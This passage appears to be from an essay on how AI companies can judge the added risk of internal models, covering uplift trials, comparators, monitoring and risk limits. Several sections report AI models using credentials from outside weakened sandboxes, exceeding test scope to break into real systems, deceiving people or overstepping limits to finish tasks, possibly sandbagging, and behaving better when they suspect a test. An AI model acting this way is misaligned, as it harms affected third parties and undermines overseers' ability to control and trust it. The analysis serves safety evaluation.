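| 30% | 33% | 10 points | about 540 |
| 30% | 35% | 10 points | about 1,080 |
| 30% | 30% | 5 points | about 1,040 |

With 60 people per group, the company would have only about a one-in-three chance of passing even if the two models were equally useful. To pass in the example, the internal group could have had no more than 15 successes against the public group's 18. A small trial can pass mostly by luck, and a company that runs several and reports only the one that passes will mislead its readers.

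The margin also has to suit the task. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference is about 7 points by a standard calculation, so the result would pass a 10-point test. But 6.6% of the comparison group succeeded, so a 10-point increase would make success two and a half times as likely. Where few people succeed with public tools, a company should also limit the ratio between the two success rates.

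*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims, to guard against reporting effects that aren't real. But applying that level to an ordinary test for uplift would make it easier for a company to report that it had found none. The strict level should be used in the non-inferiority test, where a one-sided 0.005 level would raise the number needed in the table's first row from 260 to about 490.

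Few companies will recruit more than 500 people for one safety test, and recruiting that many virologists would be even harder. Companies can learn more from each participant by counting critical failures or completed steps instead of recording only success or failure, or by having each person try similar tasks with both models. These designs still need a margin, set in the same units as the score. A company that can't run a large enough trial should call its result inconclusive and rely more on restricting and monitoring access.

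### Making the comparison fair

Even a large trial will mislead if the testers treat the two models differently.

**Prompting effort and tools should be equal.** In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training, including practice with a web browser, but did not retrain the competing open-weight models or give them all the same tools. The retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing on a set of outside biology tests, but part of that lead may have come from the extra training.

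This bias is cautious because it exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. The researchers reason that if a competitor still outperforms gpt-oss, the competitor really is more capable. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations another open-weight model already scored at or near the larger gpt-oss model. A company judging an internal model can accept unequal effort if the extra effort goes into its own model. It should not spend weeks getting the best out of the public model and then run the internal one with default prompts.

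**Safeguards should match across the models being compared.** The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, whereas the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers from other models that refused. The zero is a misleading measure of what gpt-oss knew about the subject, because the version without refusals beat the human expert baseline after further training.

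The Mythos Preview trial may have a similar problem. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group used a helpful-only model but doesn't say this about the Opus 4.6 group. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, part of the gap between the groups is due to refusals rather than ability. A company can separate the two effects by first comparing both models with safeguards off, then comparing the versions an employee could use.

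**The tests should be hard enough to show a difference, but not so hard that every model fails.** *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of a test that was too easy. OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on a virology benchmark by asking them to choose a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. When the benchmark's creators later asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier version had hidden. In the gpt-oss study, every model scored 0% on a set of simulated network attacks unless it had hints, so those tests could not rank the models.

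Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview omits the biological and chemical tests on which Opus 4.5 had already scored too close to the maximum for further progress to show. On two longer virology tasks that remained, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. A better model had little room to score higher, especially on the second task, so the small differences are weak evidence that the models are equally dangerous.

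Anthropic was more careful in interpreting a later test of how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. A helpful-only version scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company judged the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

**Neither group's tools should change during the trial.** Hong and colleagues gave the AI group new models as they came out, including GPT-5 on 7 August, so its tools improved partway through. Four of the 76 people in the internet group also reported occasionally using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model versions and monitoring whether participants follow the rules. The rules are easier to enforce in an insider trial because the comparison group is allowed to use public AI. The company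 only has to keep those participants away from the internal model, which it controls access to.

### What companies report

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the company describes it in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, which Delaney and colleagues recommend following. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the test and its grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores, the baseline and the interpretation. For a comparison, the most useful details are the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. A company making a marginal-risk case should report all of these for both its own model and the comparator.

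STREAM assesses the reporting rather than the test itself, so a company can describe a poor benchmark perfectly and score well. Its criteria don't apply to uplift trials, although an appendix offers preliminary guidance on them. If publishing the details would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

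Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. STREAM has 23 criteria, counting alternatives once, and at least one report fully or partly met 16 of them. The reports met a smaller share of the criteria for individual benchmarks. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any benchmark.

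No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions. The last omission matters most for a marginal-risk case, because a company that hasn't said in advance how much uplift is too much can find any result acceptable. All three reports predate STREAM, so they show where practice started rather than how companies report now.

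### If someone steals the model

An insider might take a copy of the model instead of using it at work. A stolen model adds risk only so far as it lets the thieves do more than they could with what they already have:

**added risk = chance of theft × (chance of harm with the stolen model − chance of harm without it)**

Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 2%, and the stolen model would raise the thieves' chance of causing some harm from 10% to 16%. Theft then adds 0.12 percentage points to the risk of that harm. If a new open-weight model lets the same people reach 15% without stealing anything, the added risk falls to 0.02 points.

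For weight theft, the comparator should usually be the best open-weight model, because a provider's controls don't restrict people who run stolen weights or open ones. Stealing a closed model's weights can therefore add risk even when anyone can pay to use that model.

Delaney and colleagues mostly set outside thieves aside, but their reason concerns only the chance of theft. The harm from a successful theft may be much greater if the internal model is more capable. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are also the people best able to steal a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that state-backed groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even modest improvements could matter more when such groups have specialists and advanced laboratories.

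*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that builds on the reporting guide, proposes "differential security", under which companies would apply a stronger security standard to any internal model that poses more risk than their leading public model. The essay puts current security at about level 3 of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level can probably stop criminal groups and insider threats, but not the best-resourced states. For riskier internal models, the essay proposes a minimum of roughly level 4, which can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.

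The proposal puts the extra protection where the substitution argument is weakest, and a company could start on it before it can afford to protect everything to the same standard. There is also evidence that such protection is needed. According to the essay, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Project Glasswing launched, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The group used the model, but the essay does not report that anyone took its weights.

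The weak point is the comparison with the company's own public model. If that model is closed, its weights are also worth stealing, but they would stay at the lower standard. A company could also move an internal model to the lower standard by releasing it as a service, even though its weights would be just as useful to a thief. Using the best open-weight model as the threshold would fix both problems, but it would cover many more models and cost more. The essay presents internal models as the minimum starting point, which is a reasonable way to set priorities.

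Its proposal for an inventory may be more immediately useful. Companies would list every internal model, including helpful-only versions, versions with extra cyber or biological training, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. An automated process would then decide which ones need a full assessment. A company that tests only its flagship model could easily miss a lesser-known version that would help an insider more. Even with stronger protection of the weights, an employee with permission to use such a version could ask it for help, so the company would still need to limit who can use it and check what they do with it.

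## Comparing the risk that the model itself misbehaves

A public chatbot cannot sabotage a company's next training run because it has no access to the company's training systems, and more people using it does not make such sabotage more likely. A company therefore cannot point to public models to show that its internal model adds little risk of this kind. The useful comparison is often with the company's previous model in the same internal role.

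Delaney and colleagues don't draw this distinction. They apply their marginal standard to both autonomous misbehaviour and insider threats, and think many kinds of evidence about both are most informative when they compare the internal model with public ones. But when they summarise what a company should report, they mention that comparison only for the help an insider would get. Their list for autonomous misbehaviour includes permissions, monitoring systems and logs of past incidents, and a public chatbot has no equivalent of these.

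### The previous model in the same role

If a company decides not to use its new model, its engineers will keep writing code with the old one, which will keep whatever access it already has. The old model's risk therefore belongs in the baseline.

For a job that no model has done before, such as approving training runs, the baseline is people doing the work. All of the risk of a model misbehaving in that job is therefore new.

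A public model is a fair comparator if the company would otherwise give it the same job and the same access. It is not enough for the public and internal models to be the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and anyone can use Fable. Fable's release may reduce what a malicious employee gains from the internal copy, but it does not reduce the chance that the internal copy damages Anthropic's training code.

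Public models matter slightly more if the feared harm is escape, because a model that copied itself out of the company would join many others already running outside it. But the risks from separate models mostly add up, as in the earlier calculation for independent risks.

Anthropic already compares new models with earlier ones. Its Alignment Risk Update for Mythos Preview counts experience with prior models as evidence, along with deployment and usage patterns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the equivalent part of the Mythos 5.2 system card as a "delta", or change from earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he tentatively agrees with Anthropic that misalignment risk remains low, but complains that its marginal assessments come down to "vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little, and the company decides whether the new model has crossed a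 threshold.

### What that comparison leaves out

A new model can match its predecessor and still be too dangerous if the company misjudged the predecessor. Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 had this weakness. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. It had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low risk from misalignment, and Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties.

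Fable 5 is a configuration of the same model as Mythos 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated very low in June. Six days after the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic then rated overall misalignment risk as low rather than very low. Saying that Opus 5 was no worse than Fable 5 was therefore less reassuring than it had sounded in July, though none of this means that Opus 5 was worse.

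Comparing two models can also miss a flaw they share. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic at least twice accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such training may teach a model to keep bad reasoning out of its chain of thought. The accidents affected both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so a comparison could show no added risk even if both had become harder to monitor. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much its accident had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

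If an old model had corrupted its successor's training data, the two might behave alike in every test, and the old one would be useless as a baseline. A company can partly protect itself by also comparing the new model with one that was not involved in its training.

### Which evidence can be compared

Some evidence about misbehaviour describes the model, and testers can collect it for any model they can run. The rest describes the job the company has given the model.

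| | Can be compared with public models | Cannot be compared with public models |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Benchmark scores, ability to hide reasoning, ability to recognise a test | How much real work the model can do in the company's own code and systems |
| **Motive** | Behaviour in staged tests, cheating on tasks | Incidents during internal use |
| **Opportunity** | Very little | Permissions, scale of use, human review, monitoring |

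The company can still compare the new model with the old one on everything in the right-hand column. This comparison requires records from before the switch, so the company should start keeping them before it has a new model to defend.

### Means

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

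These results cover only public models, but they give a rough idea of how large the gap with an internal model might be. At that pace, six weeks of extra progress lengthens the horizon by about 30%, and six months more than triples it. If a company holds back its best model for six months, its staff could therefore be using a model well beyond the best public ones. Individual models can be far from the trend, so the company should test its own model.

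The same METR update warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because too few tasks are hard enough. METR (2026) had already noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered its tasks. When it corrected one modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. An error like that distorts the comparison a company needs to make between its newest model and an older one.

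Other errors largely cancel out when models are compared. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR has overestimated how long its tasks take people, every model's horizon is too long, but the ratio between two models may still be about right. This favours comparison, because "twice the horizon of the best public model" is a safer claim than "cannot do tasks longer than 50 hours". ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

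The abilities that matter most for sabotage are also difficult to score. A saboteur has to judge which change will do damage and what a reviewer will notice, and no automatic check can grade that judgement the way it grades code. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting that METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

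A company that compares only coding scores could overestimate or underestimate the added risk from its internal model. The model might be far better than public ones at coding but no better at deceiving a reviewer, or the reverse. It might also underperform on purpose, which would make it look closer to public models than it is. Delaney and colleagues say any argument that a model lacks the means to misbehave must account for this possibility.

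### Motive

Testers look for bad motives by giving a model what appears to be an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. They also count how often it cheats, for example by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work. A company can run both kinds of test on a competitor's public model as well as on its own. It can also look for evidence in the internal workings of its own models and open-weight ones, but usually not in those of a competitor's closed model.

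Even a fair comparison with a competitor's model is of limited use. If both models try to disable their monitoring in 2% of tests, the competitor's result does not make the company's own training systems any less exposed. Delaney and colleagues treat serious misbehaviour by any developer's model as a warning, because the likely causes are not specific to one company's training methods. They want each company to explain why its own models would not do the same. A dangerous public model therefore lowers an internal model's marginal risk from insider threats, but is a reason to worry more about the internal model misbehaving autonomously.

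Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 show how much a conclusion about motive can depend on the comparator. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

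| Model | Share of scenarios | Mythos 5.2's rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 6% lower |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 92% lower |

Mythos 5.2 behaved much better than Mythos 5 and about as well as Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would each have to be tested on roughly 60,000 scenarios before a gap of 0.2 percentage points between them became statistically significant. Whichever model it is compared with, Mythos 5.2 still left the sandbox's limits in about one scenario in 32.

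Mythos 5 is a lenient comparator because it overstepped the limits of AISI's tests and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.2 from its staff, they would probably have kept using Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so those models belong in the baseline. The 39% figure mostly reflects how badly Mythos 5 behaved, but it is still worth reporting because it suggests that Anthropic can reduce this behaviour.

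Similarly, a safety case could truthfully describe Claude Sonnet 5 as riskier than its predecessor or as no more capable than models Anthropic already had, depending on the comparison. Anthropic judged its alignment risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models, and considered it less capable than its Opus- and Mythos-class models.

### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This also weakens comparisons between models, because if models behave better when they suspect a test, the more suspicious of two models will score better even if both behave the same in real work.

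Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 30% of the scenarios as tests, it misbehaves in 7.3% of them overall. Its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 60% as tests, so it misbehaves in 4.6% overall. The measured rate has fallen by more than a third, but the rate in real use is still 10%.

Anthropic also checked whether models suspected they were being tested without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema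 (2026), discusses these results.

These percentages come from a different set of tests, so they can't be used to correct the sandbox results, but they make the near-tie with Opus 5.5 harder to interpret. If awareness reduces misbehaviour, and Mythos 5.2 was also more aware than Opus 5.5 in the sandbox, it could behave worse than Opus 5.5 in real use. The fall from 39% is more robust, because awareness alone could explain it only if Mythos 5.2 recognised more than nine in ten scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in every one it recognised, assuming that Mythos 5 recognised none.

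cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. A company that relies on such comparisons should at least report each model's results separately for transcripts with and without signs of awareness. If the new model is better behaved only where it suspects a test, the comparison supports very little.

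### Opportunity and exposure

A model's opportunities for harm depend on what it may do, how often it does it and who checks it. Delaney and colleagues ask companies for several kinds of evidence that have no counterpart in a public chatbot. Companies would report, among other things, whether models can run commands or change code, how much of their code goes into production without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch. They would also run trials in which a model deliberately tries to get past all of the controls at once.

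Scale of use is the easiest part to overlook, because test results are given as rates. Suppose a company's old model takes 2 harmful actions per million and its new one takes 1. The new model is more useful, so staff give it more work, and the number of actions grows from 10 million to 100 million a year. Harmful actions then rise from 20 to 100 a year, even though the rate has halved.

| | Harmful actions per million | Actions per year | Expected harmful actions |
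|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old level of use | 2 | 10 million | 20 |
| New model, old level of use | 1 | 10 million | 10 |
| **New model, new level of use** | **1** | **100 million** | **100** |
| Old model, new level of use | 2 | 100 million | 200 |

Expected incidents rise from 20 to 100. At the old level of use, the new model's better behaviour would have cut them from 20 to 10, but the extra use adds 90. With ten times the use, expected incidents would stay at 20 only if the new model's rate were a tenth of the old one's.

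The company could reply, as in the last row of the table, that it would have expanded the old model's use to 100 million actions anyway, so the new model halves incidents from 200 to 100. The marginal effect of the same deployment is then either 80 more incidents or 100 fewer, depending on what the company would otherwise have done. Staff usually give a new model more work because it can do more, so the increase in use results from the deployment, and 80 more is the fairer figure. A company that prefers the figure of 100 fewer should show that it had planned the expansion before it had the new model.

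Incidents also differ in how much harm they do. Monitors may stop most of them. If the company missed 10% of the 20 incidents, it can keep the number missed at two by missing only 2% of the 100. But new permissions can make each incident worse, because a harmful change does more damage if the model can put code into production than if it can only suggest the change to an engineer. A safety case should therefore report the rate, the number of actions and the permissions for both models.

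Actual rates of misbehaviour are hard to measure. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. At that upper limit, 100 million responses would include 10,000 such actions. The figure also covers only responses that Anthropic monitored and actions that its monitors recognised.

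The choice of denominator can make an incident look common or almost impossible. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases like its July break-ins. The company had found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. A fourth turned up in August, in transcripts the first scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

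| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan of cybersecurity tests | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Flagged in the wider search for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Everything in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

All three rates are arithmetically correct. The last is reassuring mainly because the search included so many transcripts with no sign of internet access, where such a break-in could hardly have happened. In the four incidents, testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. To predict incidents among agents with internet access, a company should use a rate from similar conditions and count the old and new models' actions in the same way.

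Outsiders rarely have the numbers for such a calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, which depends partly on how heavily staff use it. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That reason may be legitimate, but the redactions leave outside readers unable to compare Anthropic's internal use with its use a year earlier, or with anyone else's.

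### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most thorough outside assessment of misbehaviour by internal models is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each which non-public facts could be published, and then wrote a public report that the companies could not veto.

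METR used its scheme of means, motive and opportunity to judge whether AI agents inside these companies could launch a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without anyone's knowledge or approval. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of its work from March to June, specifies that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

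The evidence on means was mixed. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but it varied in quality and could fail.

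METR gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave. It relied more on real incidents, models' cheating on METR's own tasks and the incentives that training creates. If a company bases its argument about motive on a difference of a few percentage points between two models in staged tests, it is relying on the kind of evidence that METR largely discounted.

METR acknowledges that any company could have left the exercise without the public learning of it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good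 relations with the companies. Readers can take the conclusion as METR's honest view, but the public evidence may be incomplete.

METR's report does not measure how much more dangerous internal agents were than public models. METR tested both public and internal models, but it used both sets of results to judge what internal agents could do, and its conclusion is only about those agents. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A company can't cite the report to show that its internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond public tools.

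The report may be more useful as a baseline. METR assesses a whole company, including its use of AI and its monitoring, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than with each model release. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If the same companies take part and disclose similar information, METR could compare each company's current internal agents, under their current permissions and oversight, with the agents that did the same kinds of work in February and March. That comparison would reflect a tenfold increase in use, which a side-by-side test of two models would not. Until then, the spring conclusion is a poor guide to the models companies are using in December, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

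## Deciding whether the added risk is acceptable and reporting it

After a comparison, a company knows roughly how much its internal model adds to a risk, but it still has to decide whether that is too much. Delaney and colleagues don't settle this, because they put no number on "meaningfully greater". Companies' own frameworks rarely settle it either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Their thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

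The same review recommends stating a tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. If a company states no tolerance, its choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders can't check it or notice when the company relaxes it.

### Putting a number on "meaningfully"

A company can set its limit in at least four ways, and each lets some risks through.

| Type of limit | Example | What it lets through |
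|---|---|---|
| Non-inferiority margin | At most 5 points more success than with public tools | Harms the test leaves out, and a long series of small increases |
| Capability threshold | No model that could replace the company's researchers | Anything just below the line, however widely staff use it |
| Expert judgement | Risk is "low" | Whatever the experts overlook or feel pressure to accept |
| Ceiling on absolute risk | At most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year | Risks that the estimate leaves out or understates |

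A margin is the easiest limit to test, but 5 or 10 points is an arbitrary figure unless the company works it out from the risk it will tolerate. For an insider threat, the calculation is roughly:

**margin = tolerable added risk ÷ (chance of an attempt × chance that success in the test means success in reality)**

Suppose a company will accept an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. It puts the yearly chance that an employee will make an attempt at 1 in 1,000, and thinks one in five people who pass the test could do the same in reality. The margin is then 5 percentage points. If a foreign intelligence service is recruiting staff and the chance of an attempt is actually 1 in 100, the margin shrinks to half a percentage point. At the success rates in the earlier examples, a trial would need about 100,000 people per group to confirm a margin that small.

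The margin therefore depends on two guessed values that no trial can measure. The company should report both, so that a reader who doubts the 1 in 1,000 figure can recalculate the margin.

Capability thresholds avoid this arithmetic, but a model can add a lot of risk without crossing one. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Version 3.4 of its policy clarifies that progress at a constant overall rate doesn't count, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools. A marginal comparison would count that difference in full, because it compares the world with the tools to one without them. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February and says it has been difficult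 to define in practice.

Experts can consider things that no test measures, but they usually describe risk in words rather than numbers. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic calls some dangers "very unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely", and considers some harms "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can't tell whether "low" risk is twice as high as "very low" risk or a hundred times as high. A company that relies on expert judgement should ask each expert for a range of probabilities before the experts discuss the case, and report how far apart their answers were.

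A ceiling on absolute risk catches dangers that would seem acceptable when compared with public tools. But it covers only one company at a time, so ten companies that each stay just under 0.1% can together pose a risk of almost 1%. The ceiling works best alongside a marginal limit. In this example, the company allows at most 0.1% absolute risk and 0.02 percentage points of marginal risk a year.

| Deployment | Absolute risk | Marginal risk | Result |
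|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.01 points | Passes both |
| B | 0.08% | 0.07 points | Fails the marginal limit |
| C | 0.50% | 0.01 points | Fails the ceiling |

Deployment B's risk is under the ceiling, but nearly all of it is new. Deployment C adds almost nothing to what public tools already make possible, yet there is a one in 200 chance each year that the company's own model would be involved in a catastrophe.

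Lee and colleagues ask developers to justify how they rank conflicting limits. The company should settle this ranking before it has a result like C, because it has no ceiling in practice if a good marginal result can override it.

### Structuring the claim

Lee and colleagues also provide a pattern for arguing from marginal risk when nobody knows the right answers. The top claim is that a system is at least as safe as a named comparator for a stated task. Several supporting arguments sit under it, and an insider-threat case could adapt them like this:

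| Part of the pattern | Version for an insider threat |
|---|---|
| Top claim | An employee with the internal model and public tools is at most 5 points more likely to complete the task than one with public tools alone |
| Fair comparison | Both groups had the same task, time and training |
| Predictability | The result holds when people reword their requests |
| Capability | The trial measured what people could do with each set of tools |
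| Adversarial games | Testers who tried to get the most dangerous help found no larger gap |
| Statistics | The difference, Δ, is no larger than the margin, δ, with stated confidence, α |
| Choice of comparator | The public tools are ones an employee could really use, and the risk they pose is tolerable |

The pattern needs some changes to suit dangerous capabilities. Its measures come from *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI, where a more capable system usually does the job better. In an insider-threat test, however, a higher score means the model is more useful to an attacker, so the safety case should specify whether a higher or lower score is worse for each measure.

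Lee and colleagues combine the measures into a single index of marginal risk, so a model's consistency could offset its greater skill at hacking. Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule: one system beats another only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. If each system does better on some measure, the evaluator calls them incomparable and says what further test might decide between them. That rule is safer for an internal model, and a company should apply it to each kind of harm separately.

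The last row of the table is the hardest to support. Chen and colleagues assume that people already tolerate the risk of the existing process, which is reasonable when a government has approved it. Nobody has made a similar decision about public AI models as a whole. A company that compares its own model with them has to argue that their risk is tolerable, or admit it has shown only that its model adds little to a risk that may already be too high.

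### Why a result about tenders does not carry over to catastrophes

Lee and colleagues illustrate their pattern with a pilot in which a government used AI to help evaluate suppliers' bids for public contracts. Normally two people score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of them, working from the bid and the scoring criteria. On 200 synthetic cases, two people gave inconsistent reviews 3.0% of the time, and a person and GPT-4o did so 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude from the difference of −0.2 percentage points that the new process is no worse and slightly better.

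"Slightly better" overstates the result, since 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case. If the two rates were simple shares of independent cases, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points.

The paper also applies its limit to the wrong number. It sets δ at 5% and compares it with the AI process's 2.8% inconsistency rate, although the pattern calls for comparing it with the difference between the AI and human rates. This limits the total rate instead of the increase. If pairs of people had been inconsistent only 1% of the time, the AI process would still have passed at 2.8%, despite being almost three times as inconsistent. A 5% limit on the increase would be lenient too, because the rate could rise from 3% to 8% and still pass. Reviewers should check whether a safety case applies its limit to the total rate or to the increase.

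Even with perfect statistics, such a result would provide little evidence about catastrophes. A sample of 200 cases can reveal inconsistent reviews because they are common, but it can easily miss rarer failures. If a company runs 200 tests and sees no catastrophic failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.5% per test. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, all as realistic as actual use.

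Consistency is also a poor measure of safety, because a helpful-only model that reliably answers every question about weapons would score very well on it. Tender reviewers see whichever bids arrive, whereas a malicious employee looks for the one request that works, so an average over typical cases can miss the danger entirely. A mistake in a tender can also be put right, unlike one that starts a pandemic. In the similar process that Chen and colleagues describe, a third reviewer steps in when two scores are far apart.

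### When the internal model is far ahead of public ones

A comparison with public tools can also fail when the internal model is much stronger than any of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, saying that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

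An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is responsible for how it trains and uses its models as well as for releasing them. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that the gap exists. Outsiders can't tell how large it is, because the article relies on anonymous sources and contains no measurements. Still, neither company should assume in a safety case for its strongest model that public tools are a close substitute.

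A company in this position can argue from absolute risk, restrict the use of the model, or stop using it.

A company that argues from absolute risk must show that the deployment would be safe enough even if no public AI existed. Anthropic's August Risk Report is a useful example of how to structure this argument. In it, Anthropic makes eight main claims, treats reversible and irreversible harms separately, and lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

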